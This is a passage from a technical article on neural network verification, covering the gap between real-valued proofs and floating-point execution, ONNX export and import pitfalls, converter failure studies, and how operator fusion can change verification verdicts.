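# Soundness and reproducibility of neural network verification across model export formats

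## What a verifier proves, and about which network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about trained neural networks. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof covering every input in a given set, even an infinite one, whereas testing shows only how the network behaved on the inputs someone tried. Builders of autonomous vehicles, robots and other safety-critical systems want such proofs because a network that scores well on average can still fail on an input very close to one it handles correctly.

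The proof is about a mathematical function. The vehicle runs a program that approximates this function in limited-precision arithmetic, using a particular software library on a particular chip. The two usually agree to several decimal places, which is enough for most purposes. But the proof covers every input, so usual agreement is not enough to extend it to the program. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this difference the implementation gap. They observe that most publications in the field verify a converted copy of the network and assume that the guarantee extends to the original.

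### The problem and the possible answers

A trained network with n inputs and m outputs defines a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ. Fix a set D of inputs and a set P of acceptable outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

for all x in D, f(x) lies in P.

D and P together make up the property. A counterexample is an input in D whose output falls outside P.

In ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, a network takes five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and returns one of five advisories to the pilot. For one of its properties, D contains the situations in which the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and P contains the outputs that do not give the advisory "clear of conflict". The most common property in the literature is local robustness. For this property, D is a small region around one input x₀, such as every image whose pixels each differ from those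 of x₀ by at most ε, and P contains the output vectors in which the class of x₀ still has the highest score.

One can reduce such a property to a single number by appending a layer that subtracts each rival class's score from the correct class's score. The network is robust if the smallest of these margins over all of D is at least zero. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) write this minimum as f* in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. Most verifiers compute a provable lower bound on f* rather than f* itself, and a bound of at least zero proves the property.

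A verifier gives one of three verdicts, and the names of two can seem reversed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the query describes a counterexample. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) therefore means that no input fits the description, so the property is proved. "Sat" means that a counterexample exists. "Unknown" means that the verifier established neither. A negative lower bound on f* leaves the verdict unknown, because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose.

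A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Neither guarantee is worth much alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "unsat" is complete. The exact problem is NP-complete for networks with the usual activation functions, and every known exact method can need exponential time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries.

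### How a verifier finds a bound

A network small enough to check by hand shows the main techniques. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer of two neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

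The property is that y ≥ 0 for every allowed input. It is true, and the smallest value y ever takes is 0.25.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a weighted sum. The sum's lower limit uses each input's lower limit where its weight is positive and its upper limit where its weight is negative, and the sum's upper limit uses the reverse. Here z₁ runs from 0 + 0 = 0 to 1 + 1 = 2, and z₂ from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits puts h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1]. The output then lies between 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75 and 2 − 0 + 0.25 = 2.25. The lower limit is negative, so the verdict is unknown.

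The value −0.75 requires h₁ = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ = 1, which happens only when x₁ is 1. No input meets both conditions, but the interval calculation includes the value because it doesn't account for the two neurons reading the same inputs. The computed range is still sound because it contains the true range, but it is too wide to show whether the property holds. Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), explains that over-approximating methods can prove properties, but when they fail to, the property may or may not hold.

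Linear bound propagation remembers more. Instead of two numbers it keeps two linear functions of the inputs, one below the output and one above it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the version called CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines and substitutes backwards from the output to the input. In the example z₁ is never negative, so h₁ equals z₁ exactly. The second neuron is unstable, meaning that z₂ can take either sign. For an unstable neuron with limits l and u, the ReLU lies below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1; verifiers can tune that α to tighten the result. Since h₂ enters y with a minus sign, a lower bound on y needs the upper line, h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Substituting gives

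y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + 0.25 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25,

whose minimum is −0.25, at x₁ = x₂ = 0. That is half a unit better than intervals managed and still not enough. All the remaining error comes from the space between the line and the bent function it replaces. The method is cheap, though. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

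Branch and bound removes that error by splitting cases. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The neuron is exactly linear in each. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂ + 0.25. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.25. In both cases y is at least 0.25, so the verdict is unsat. A larger network needs many nested splits, which form a tree. The verifier drops a branch as soon as the branch's lower bound is high enough to prove the property. If it has split every unstable neuron on a branch and the bound is still negative, it can construct a counterexample there. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ patterns of active and inactive neurons, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, so the running time depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits next. α,β-CROWN, the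 verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, combines this kind of search with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor.

Mixed-integer programming hands the whole problem to a general optimisation solver. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU, h = max(0, z) with l ≤ z ≤ u, by four linear inequalities and one variable a that may only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 these inequalities force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. The solver then minimises y subject to all the constraints and, for the small network, returns exactly 0.25. The result is exact because a must be 0 or 1. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, which is much easier, but the inequalities then allow h₂ to rise as far as (z₂ + 1)/2, the same line as before, and the bound falls back to −0.25. Using this encoding, and after much work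 to tighten l and u, Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, finding a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and proving robustness for the rest.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Every step above treated x, z and h as real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which store a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits. In the IEEE 754 standard, binary32, or single precision, has 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the digits, and binary64, or double precision, has 11 and 52. An ordinary number in either format also has a leading digit that is always 1 and isn't stored, so the working precision is 24 binary digits in binary32 and 53 in binary64. Binary32 is the default in the machine learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification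 at the Software Level*).

When the exact result of an addition or multiplication needs more digits than the format has, the processor rounds it, by default to the nearest number the format can represent or, in a tie, to the neighbour whose last digit is even. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) sets out the standard model of this rounding, in which the computed result equals the exact one multiplied by (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most 2⁻²⁴ for binary32 (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) and 2⁻⁵³ for binary64 (about 10⁻¹⁶). The model does not hold for results so large that they overflow, or for results very close to zero, where only an absolute bound on the error holds.

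An error of six parts in a hundred million looks harmless. Often it is. But the bound applies to one operation, relative to that operation's own result, and a later subtraction can cancel the large numbers while leaving the error behind. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ the binary32 numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 lies exactly halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2²⁴. It follows that in binary32

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

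The two expressions are equal over the reals, but floating-point addition is not associative, so the result depends on the order of the additions. It also depends on the format. In binary64 both expressions give 1, and the same error does not appear until 2⁵³. Each neuron in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the library, the hardware and the batch size all influence the order of those additions.

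Rounding can break a property of even a single activation function. Over the reals, SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues show that the binary32 version does. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15, but about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger x = 15.00000286102294921875. Adding 1 to the second input gives a sum just above 16, where binary32 numbers lie twice as far apart as they do just below it. The sum falls halfway between two of them and rounds up, so the denominator grows by more than the numerator. A verifier that reasons over the reals would correctly prove SoftSign monotone, but the binary32 program that a user runs would violate that property.

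### From the training program to the deployed network

The network takes several forms between the function and the final program. The first is the training program, typically PyTorch or TensorFlow code together with the trained weights. An export tool then writes a file, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network as a graph of operators. Cordeiro and colleagues write f for the trained network and f* for the exported one (here f* is not the minimum above) to stress that a verifier proves properties of f*. The file specifies the operators and weights but not the order of the additions inside an operator.

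Most verifiers have a front end that first rewrites that graph to remove unsupported operators or merge several into one. *DNNV* (2021), which describes such a front end, requires the new network N′ to satisfy N(x) = N′(x) for all x. Merging a batch normalisation layer, which rescales and shifts values, into the preceding convolution meets this condition because both operations are affine, and so is their composition. However, the equality holds over the reals, and the two networks may differ in floating point, because the front end must compute and round new weights and the merged layer performs different operations from the two it replaces. Users sometimes alter the graph too. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language in which most properties are written, could refer to only one network, so people with a property about several networks merged them into one file before verification. In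 *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the verified artefact then differs from the set of artefacts that runs.

The verifier builds an internal model from the rewritten graph, in the form of intervals, linear bounds, or the constraints of an integer program. The model's variables stand for real numbers, but the verifier computes with them in floating point. As Murray stresses, rounding therefore occurs both when the network runs and in the verifier's own calculation. The two need separate treatment, because a verifier that computed in exact fractions would make no rounding error of its own but would still prove nothing about the rounding in the network.

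The last network is the deployed one, which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) write as r(x; θ, E) in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Here θ stands for the weights and E for the environment, which covers the number format, hardware, software optimisations and order of operations. Some environments can return different outputs for the same input, for instance because parallel threads finish in varying order, so r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs that the program can produce for x with a probability above zero.

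### Two meanings of "sound"

With that notation one can split soundness in two. A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it answers unsat,

for all x in D, f(x) lies in P,

where f is the real-valued network, the function that the network's formulas define when someone computes them exactly. It is practically sound for an environment E if, whenever it answers unsat,

for all x in D that E can represent, and for all z in r(x; θ, E), z lies in P.

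When developers call a verifier sound, they nearly always mean theoretically sound. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic. Practical soundness is looser than theoretical soundness in one respect and stricter in another. It covers fewer inputs, because most real numbers have no floating-point representation, so a true counterexample to the real-valued property may be an input the program can never receive. But the deployed network may produce several outputs for one input, and all of them must be acceptable. A property can therefore fail over the reals and hold in deployment, or the reverse. Safety depends mostly on catching properties that hold over the reals but fail in deployment.

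A property that holds over the reals with a good margin can still fail in floating point. Suppose the small network's constant 0.25 is replaced by −0.75 + c, where c is the output of an extra neuron that adds the constants 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. Szász and colleagues add neurons of this kind to networks to trigger hidden behaviour. Over the reals c is 1, so the function is unchanged and its minimum is still 0.25. A binary32 program that adds the three constants from left to right gets c = 0, and at x₁ = x₂ = 0 it outputs −0.75. A program that cancels the two large constants first outputs 0.25 at the same point. Both programs faithfully implement the same real-valued network, which satisfies the property, but the first program violates it.

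### The claim under test

Two versions of a network can compute the same function over the real numbers and still receive different verdicts. This claim should be examined at each step between export and verdict. It covers two kinds of disagreement, one much more serious than the other.

In the mild kind of disagreement, the verifier returns unsat for one version of a network and unknown for the other, which can waste time and lose a proof but doesn't give anyone a false guarantee. Suppose one layer computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes w = u + v, with no ReLU in between. If the inputs are between 0 and 1, interval propagation through the two layers gives w a range of [−1, 3]. If the layers are merged into one, w becomes 2x₁, with a range of [0, 2]. The verifier can then prove the property w ≥ −0.5 for the merged version but returns unknown for the original. Linear bound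 propagation is exact on a chain of linear functions, so it gives the same result for both. Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 consists of networks transformed in this way without changing the function they compute.

A disagreement is more serious when one version is proved and the other has a counterexample. Two theoretically sound verifiers cannot both be right if they disagree this way about the same real-valued function, so either there is an error or the answers concern different objects, such as the function and a binary32 run of it. The extra neuron produces this conflict. A verifier working over the reals answers unsat, while a tester who runs the left-to-right program at the origin gets −0.75.

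## Exporting a network to a file and reading it back

A conflict between versions can arise before any verifier runs, when an export tool turns the training program into a file. The small network from the previous section, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and output y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25, is enough to show how. If it exists as a PyTorch program called `model`, one line exports it to ONNX:

```
torch.onnx.export(model, torch.zeros(1, 2), "small.onnx", opset_version=17)
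```

The call supplies the program, an example input (one row of two numbers), a file name and an opset, which is a numbered version of ONNX's set of operators.

Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, divide an exporter's work into five stages. It loads the program as a graph, replaces the framework's operations with ONNX operators, optimises the graph, writes it to disk and validates the result. The replacement stage, node conversion, is not always one for one. PyTorch's function for the maximum of each row returns both the largest value and its position, so in the paper's example the exporter needs two ONNX nodes, ReduceMax and ArgMax.

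### Capturing the graph

A PyTorch model is Python code and may contain loops and branches. PyTorch's older exporter extracts a graph by tracing: it runs the code once on an example input and records the tensor operations that occur. The graph therefore omits any operations the code performs only on other inputs. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) list this as one of the ways an exported network can differ from the original program.

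Suppose a program uses a Python `if` to return x when x ≥ 0 and 3x otherwise. Tracing with x = 1 records only the first branch, so the file contains the identity function. A sound verifier given that file will prove that the output is at least −1 for every x between −1 and 1, but the program returns −3 at x = −1. PyTorch prints a warning when traced code branches on a tensor's value, but still writes the file.

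Newer versions of PyTorch capture the graph with torch.export, which analyses the code and raises an error at such a branch until the programmer rewrites it with a dedicated conditional operator. An error is a much better outcome for verification. The example input still matters because, by default, the captured graph accepts only inputs of the same shape.

The exporter also has to capture the right mode, because some layers behave differently in training and inference. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training and does nothing during inference. Batch normalisation computes γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, taking the mean μ and variance σ² from the current batch during training and from stored values during inference. Ignoring the tiny ε, a layer with γ = 1, β = 0, a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1 maps 3 to 3 during inference. In a training batch of 1 and 3, it maps 3 to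 1. A network exported in training mode may therefore give an input different outputs depending on the rest of the batch, in which case there is no function f of a single input for a verifier to analyse. Users avoid this by switching the model to inference mode before exporting it.

### What the file fixes

Written out as text, the exported file for the small network looks roughly like this:

```
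opset    17
input    x   float32 [1, 2]
weights  W1  float32 [2, 2] = [[1, 1], [1, -1]]
         b1  float32 [2]    = [0, 0]
         W2  float32 [1, 2] = [[1, -1]]
         b2  float32 [1]    = [0.25]
node 1   Gemm(x, W1, b1, transB=1) -> z
node 2   Relu(z)                   -> h
node 3   Gemm(h, W2, b2, transB=1) -> y
output   y   float32 [1, 1]
```

Gemm multiplies two matrices and adds a third. The setting transB=1 transposes the second matrix before the multiplication, which is necessary because PyTorch stores one row of weights per output neuron. If the programmer had written each layer as a multiplication followed by an addition, the file would represent the same function with five nodes, with MatMul and Add in place of each Gemm. *SlimONNX*, a developer's account of a tool that simplifies ONNX graphs for verifiers, gives an example of this form.

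The file stores the weights bit for bit, along with their element types. Every binary32 number is an exact real number, so the weights of the real-valued network are unambiguous. They may differ slightly from what the programmer typed. If the programmer typed 0.1, the file holds about 0.1000000015, and the verifier has to use that value.

The operators are less well defined. ONNX has no formal semantics, and its documentation describes each operator in prose. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the entry for convolution describes the operator in one sentence, essentially that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For details, this entry and others refer the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow, which have their own version histories.

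Even the entry for a simple operator can leave some results undefined. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) reproduces the entry for Abs, which gives the formula y = |x| and a list of permitted element types, including int8. An int8 number lies between −128 and 127, so the absolute value of −128, which is 128, does not fit in the output. The formula does not specify the result in this case, and NumPy returns −128.

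Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, offer a scale for gaps of this sort, designed for aircraft certification:

- SL0 gives formulas over the real numbers or the integers.
- SL1 adds the number formats and the behaviour on overflow.
- SL2 adds the order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as exp.
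- SL3 adds the mapping to hardware, including registers, rounding mode and any units that multiply and add in one step.

On this scale, an ONNX file provides SL0, as far as the prose specification allows, and part of SL1. It does not specify the order of additions, which belongs to SL2.

Valot and colleagues allow the conversion to introduce a limited error instead of requiring SL3 for every system. If the designers allow a maximum error of 0.10 on their test set and the trained network's maximum error is 0.07, then by the triangle inequality the deployed network can differ from the trained one by up to 0.03 on that set and still pass. This argument covers only the finitely many inputs in the test set. Carrying over a verified property would require a bound on the difference between the two networks over the whole input set D, and a proof that the trained network satisfies the property with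 at least that much margin.

### Opsets change

Each ONNX file declares the version of its operator set, or opset, because an operator's definition can change between versions. By 2023 Jajal and colleagues counted 18 opsets, with 149 operator additions and 217 updates. For example, the definition of Softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, changed in opset 13. Up to opset 12, Softmax flattened its input to two dimensions, by default keeping only the first dimension separate, and normalised each row. Since opset 13 it has normalised along one dimension, by default the last. Given a 1 × 2 × 2 block of zeros and default settings, the older operator returns 0.25 everywhere and the newer one returns 0.5. A parser that ignores the opset number will compute the wrong output for one of the two versions.

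Smaller discrepancies are harder to explain. *SlimONNX* reports that one network failed verification during preparation for VNN-COMP 2024, with numerical differences of about 10⁻⁸, and that upgrading the ONNX library from version 1.16 to 1.17 fixed the problem. It attributes the failure to a change in batch normalisation between opsets 16 and 17. This is doubtful, because ONNX revised that operator at opsets 14 and 15, not 17. *SlimONNX* also attributes differences of the same size to code that mixed binary32 and binary64 weights. Its advice to pin the exact version of every library is sensible whatever the cause.

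VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves the opset out of the property file. Roy and colleagues want the verifier to read the opset from the network file and to stop with an error if a query involves networks with different opsets. They add that people should record the ONNX version for every verification task but sometimes don't.

### Reading the file back

The verifier must then translate the exported file back into a form it can analyse. Some verifiers use their own parsers. *CAMUS* (2019) describes an early parser, ONNX2SMT, which derived its data types from ONNX's published file description and turned the graph into logical formulas. It handled addition, multiplication, max pooling and two-dimensional convolution, but did not yet support reshaping or normalisation. Other verifiers use existing importers. α,β-CROWN rebuilds the network as a PyTorch model with a conversion library, and NNV, which is written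 in MATLAB, uses MATLAB's importer. A verifier built on JAX, Google's numerical library, needs a similar converter. ONNX Runtime, the standard engine for executing ONNX files, can compute the output for any single input but does not supply bounds over a set of inputs.

None of these routes has to cover the whole standard. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 ONNX operators and says the platform's own representation supports a subset of opset 13. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) list only 21 operators for VNN-LIB in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. They kept the list short partly so that everyone would understand what each operator meant.

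An unsupported operator usually causes a visible export failure. *On-Meter Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a study of solar power forecasting on electricity meters, describes networks that would not export because one of their operations had no ONNX equivalent. ONNX lets developers define a custom operator and write the code that executes it inside the inference engine. The export then succeeds, but the file does not include that code, so a verifier that receives only the file cannot determine what the operator computes.

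Mismatched conventions are worse because they often raise no error. Suppose a filter adds each pair of neighbouring numbers in the sequence 1, 2, 3, with one zero of padding to keep the length at three. ONNX's SAME_UPPER setting puts the zero at the end, which gives 3, 5, 3, while SAME_LOWER puts it at the beginning, which gives 1, 3, 5. An importer that confuses the two settings produces a network whose outputs have the right shape but the wrong values. Average pooling can go wrong in a similar way, because by default PyTorch counts padded zeros in the average and ONNX leaves them out.

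The transB setting in the small network shows how testing can miss such a bug. An importer that ignored transB would still compute the first layer correctly, because W1 is symmetric. It would crash on W2, because the shapes would not match. On a square matrix that is not symmetric, it would run without crashing but compute a different function.

Layout errors put the right values in the wrong positions. In one notation that Demarchi and colleagues describe, a property identifies each entry of a multi-dimensional input by a single number. Their text prescribes row-major order, in which the last index changes fastest, but the formula beneath it makes the first index change fastest. In an input with two rows and three columns, counting from 0, the second entry of the top row is number 1 according to the text and number 2 according to the formula. A tool that applied the formula to an image would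 rearrange its pixels and prove robustness around the scrambled image instead of the original.

Input normalisation often happens outside the exported file. Suppose the deployed system subtracts a mean from each pixel and divides by 0.25 before calling the network, and the user wants robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.01. These become changes of up to 0.04 at the network's input. If the user writes 0.01 in the property, the proof covers pixel changes of only up to 0.0025, a quarter of the intended radius, even though every tool has worked correctly.

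ONNX's own checker gives limited protection. The ONNX project's *Security Assurance Case* warns that loading a file does not run the checker and that even a validated file may contain nodes that violate the specification. A better defence, which takes little effort, is to run the same inputs through the training program, ONNX Runtime and the verifier's internal model and compare the outputs. Almost any input will reveal swapped padding. As George and colleagues remark, a robustness certificate for the wrong padding convention is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation. The comparison reveals the lost branch in the tracing example only if some test input is negative. It cannot reveal the normalisation mistake, because all three versions of the network agree and the error is in the property.

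### How often converters fail

Jajal and colleagues present their work as the first systematic failure analysis of these converters. They first surveyed 92 engineers recruited through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models; the response rate was 4%. About 42% used ONNX. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems, 32 said they commonly had them, most often crashes and differences in performance between the original and the converted model.

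They then read 200 closed bug reports, 100 each for the PyTorch and TensorFlow exporters. Node conversion accounted for 148 of the failures. In 112 cases the tool crashed, and in 65 it produced a "wrong model", a well-formed file that computes something other than the original. Confusion over types caused 30 of those 65. Wrong models make up 33% of the reported bugs, but this is weak evidence of how often an export goes wrong. The percentage may also be too low, because a wrong model, unlike a crash, gets reported only if someone compares outputs.

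To measure failure rates, they converted 1,761 real models that exist in both frameworks and 3,544 random networks generated by NNSmith. They ran each original and its exported file on the same inputs and counted a mismatch if any output differed by 10⁻⁷ or more.

| Exporter and models | Started | Ran in ONNX Runtime | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, real | 1,761 | 1,372 | 11 |
| TensorFlow, real | 1,761 | 1,221 | 9 |
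| PyTorch, random | 1,724 | 981 | 100 |
| TensorFlow, random | 1,820 | 263 | 220 |

Among real models that ran, the mismatch rate is below 1%. Jajal and colleagues report a rate of 9% for random networks, but they divide by all the networks generated, most of which never ran. Among the random networks that ran, the rate is 26%.

It is unclear how many of these mismatches are errors of meaning rather than rounding differences, because the threshold is extremely strict. Neighbouring binary32 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, and larger ones are further apart, so outputs of magnitude 1 or more must match to the last bit. An exporter that only changed the order of some additions could fail. PyTorch's checking tool uses the same threshold, whereas NNSmith uses 10⁻³. The tests can also miss errors, because they used the owners' example inputs for real models and 100 random inputs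 for each generated model.

The cause of the mismatches is still unclear. Correct and mismatched networks used nearly the same operators, so no single operator explains the failures. Sequences of operators distinguished the two groups better. Of the 320 mismatched random networks, 312 contained a sequence that also occurred in another mismatched network but never in a correct one. Checking an importer one operator at a time could therefore miss these failures. Only 37 of the sequences in mismatched networks also appeared in the converters' test suites. Large opset releases were not followed by many more failures (the rank correlation was 0.34), although the bug reports rarely gave an ONNX version and the match to releases is approximate.

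The bug reports date from 2023 or earlier, and PyTorch has since made the torch.export route its default, so today's rates could be higher or lower. Later evidence is narrower. Valot and colleagues exported several industrial networks through ONNX in 2025 and found that the resulting implementations could still meet the original accuracy requirements, even at reduced precision. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but the result covers only accuracy on test sets.

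### Other formats

Verifiers read other formats before ONNX. The ACAS Xu networks came as .nnet files, a plain-text format for fully connected networks with ReLU in the hidden layers. The format needs no operator definitions because it allows only one architecture. It also stores the minimum, maximum, mean and range of each input, so the normalisation constants are in the same file as the weights. This helps only if the program reading the file applies them, which the verifier Marabou does only on request. The weights are stored as decimal text, which needs at least nine significant digits to preserve a binary32 number reliably.

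NNEF, from the Khronos Group, describes the graph in readable text and keeps the weights in separate binary files. Its specification gives formulas for many operators, so it defines operators more strictly than ONNX does, but it leaves most questions of numerical precision to the implementer. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extends NNEF with an execution model. Developers can then describe how to split the work among processors, in a form that lets others trace each change and confirm that it preserves the semantics.

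PyTorch has two formats of its own. TorchScript saves a program in a restricted form of Python and can keep branches if the user compiles the code instead of tracing it. The torch.export format saves a graph of PyTorch operators with conditions on the input shapes. Both avoid the translation into ONNX operators, and in both the installed version of PyTorch determines what each operator computes.

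| Format | Meaning of operators | Element types | Input normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| .nnet | Fixed by the one permitted architecture | Not stated; decimal text | Stored |
| ONNX | Prose, by opset | Stored | Only if exported as nodes |
| NNEF | Formulas for many operators | Mostly left open | Only if part of the graph |
| TorchScript | PyTorch's implementation | Stored | Only if part of the program |
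| torch.export | PyTorch's implementation | Stored | Only if part of the program |

None of the five formats currently specifies the order of additions. For a small fully connected network, .nnet is arguably the clearest, but it cannot express a convolution. ONNX became the standard format for verifiers because it supports far more architectures and most frameworks can export to it.

### The safety-related profile

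Aircraft makers and their suppliers need a stricter format for certification, and several of them are trying to build one out of ONNX. In 2023, *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* mentioned a working group for an aeronautics profile, a restricted version of the standard in which every permitted operator has a precise meaning. The ONNX Safety-Related Profile group, or SONNX, followed in 2024. Its members include Airbus, Thales, the French research bodies ONERA and CEA, the University of Minho and the software company Critical Software. In *SONNX*, a talk at the 2026 DATE conference, Jenn described the aim as meeting industrial safety requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard, and presented initial results.

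Two papers from the group, accepted in 2026, show what the drafts look like. One specifies operators and the other graphs, according to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*. For each operator, the code that accompanies the operator paper, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, starts from a document that describes the operator in words, defines it mathematically and gives examples. The document marks which restrictions come from ONNX and which from the profile. Next come a formal definition in Why3, a program verification tool, and a concrete implementation with a proof that it refines the definition. Why3 then extracts C code from the result. The graph paper defines an execution that can proceed in more than one way, then gives an implementation and proves it deterministic and correct.

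Critical Software proposes to use the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. This would give verifiers and runtimes a common standard of correctness, which ONNX's prose specification does not. Testing would not prove the faster implementations correct, because it covers only some of the possible inputs. The work is at an early stage. Cordeiro and colleagues called the group "embryonic" in January 2025, and the only complete network in the operator paper's code is a logistic regression. In May 2026 Roy and colleagues noted that the group had announced no release date for the profile.

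## Operator fusion and other changes to the graph

An exported graph rarely reaches a verifier or a device unchanged. Developers often run an optimisation tool on the file first. The verifier's front end may then rewrite the graph again, and ONNX Runtime by default optimises every network it loads. Many of these changes are operator fusions, which replace several operators with one that computes the same real-valued function. A fused network usually runs faster, and a verifier has fewer kinds of operator to handle.

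These changes can alter a verdict in two ways. A verifier may compute tighter bounds for one version of the graph than for the other, even in exact arithmetic. The original and changed graphs also round at different points, so their outputs may differ when they run. Both effects occur even when every tool works correctly, and faulty optimisers add further errors.

### Folding batch normalisation

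The most common fusion removes a batch normalisation that follows a linear or convolutional layer. Let the layer compute z = Wx + b, and write s = √(σ² + ε) for the denominator of the normalisation. In inference mode, substituting z into the formula gives

γ(Wx + b − μ)/s + β = (γW/s)x + γ(b − μ)/s + β.

The right-hand side is another linear layer, with weights and bias

W′ = γW/s, b′ = γ(b − μ)/s + β.

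The optimiser stores W′ and b′ and deletes the normalisation node. Each output channel has its own γ, β, μ and σ², so each channel's γ/s multiplies one row of W, or one filter of a convolution. For example, if z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, with μ = 3, s = 2, γ = 4 and β = 0.5, the folded layer is 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 3.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, z is 2 and the normalisation returns 4(2 − 3)/2 + 0.5 = −1.5, as does the folded layer.

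The optimiser must also check that no other node reads z, because z no longer exists after the fusion. *SlimONNX* describes a check that counts the nodes using the layer's output and skips the fusion unless there is exactly one. The fusion must also use the model's own value of ε, which defaults to 0.00001 in PyTorch and 0.001 in Keras, TensorFlow's high-level library. For a channel with σ² = 0.01, using one default in place of the other changes the scale by about 5%.

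Folding in the other direction, from a normalisation into the convolution after it, is riskier because of padding. Suppose the normalisation adds 1 to every value, and the convolution adds each pair of neighbours, with one padding zero at the end. The input 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4, and the convolution returns 5, 7, 4. Folding moves the added ones into the bias, so each output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs plus 2. This gives 5, 7, 5. The last value is wrong because the padding zero never passed through the normalisation, but the new bias still adds 1 for it.

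*DNNV* avoids this error. Its front end turns a normalisation that has no suitable layer before it into a small convolution, and merges that with the next convolution only if neither pads with zeros. *SlimONNX* disables the fusion for one benchmark of image-generating networks for the same reason. The same account later describes the opposite order, convolution first, as the unsafe one. This seems to be a mistake, because a normalisation that follows a convolution acts on its finished outputs, so padding cannot affect it.

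### Merging layers and removing nodes

Two linear layers with no activation function between them also collapse into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The merged layer can have more weights than the two layers it replaces. If the first layer reduces 1,000 values to 10 and the second expands them to 1,000 again, the two layers have 20,000 weights in total, while the merged layer has a million.

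A simpler fusion turns a MatMul followed by an Add into one Gemm. It is valid only for two-dimensional data, because Gemm doesn't accept batches of matrices.

Constant folding computes in advance any part of the graph that does not depend on the input. If a file stores σ² and ε separately and contains nodes that add them and take the square root, the optimiser can compute the result, s, once and store it. The stored value may differ in its last digit from what the runtime would have computed, for instance if the optimiser uses a different precision.

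Optimisers also delete nodes that do nothing, such as dropout in inference mode or a reshape to the shape the data already has. Unlike fusion, this leaves the remaining arithmetic unchanged. *DNNV* describes another harmless change, moving an activation function ahead of a reshape. The function acts on each number separately, so their arrangement doesn't affect the results.

### Tighter and looser bounds

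An earlier example added x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂ in two linear layers. Their biases are zero and their weights are

W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], W₂ = [1, 1],

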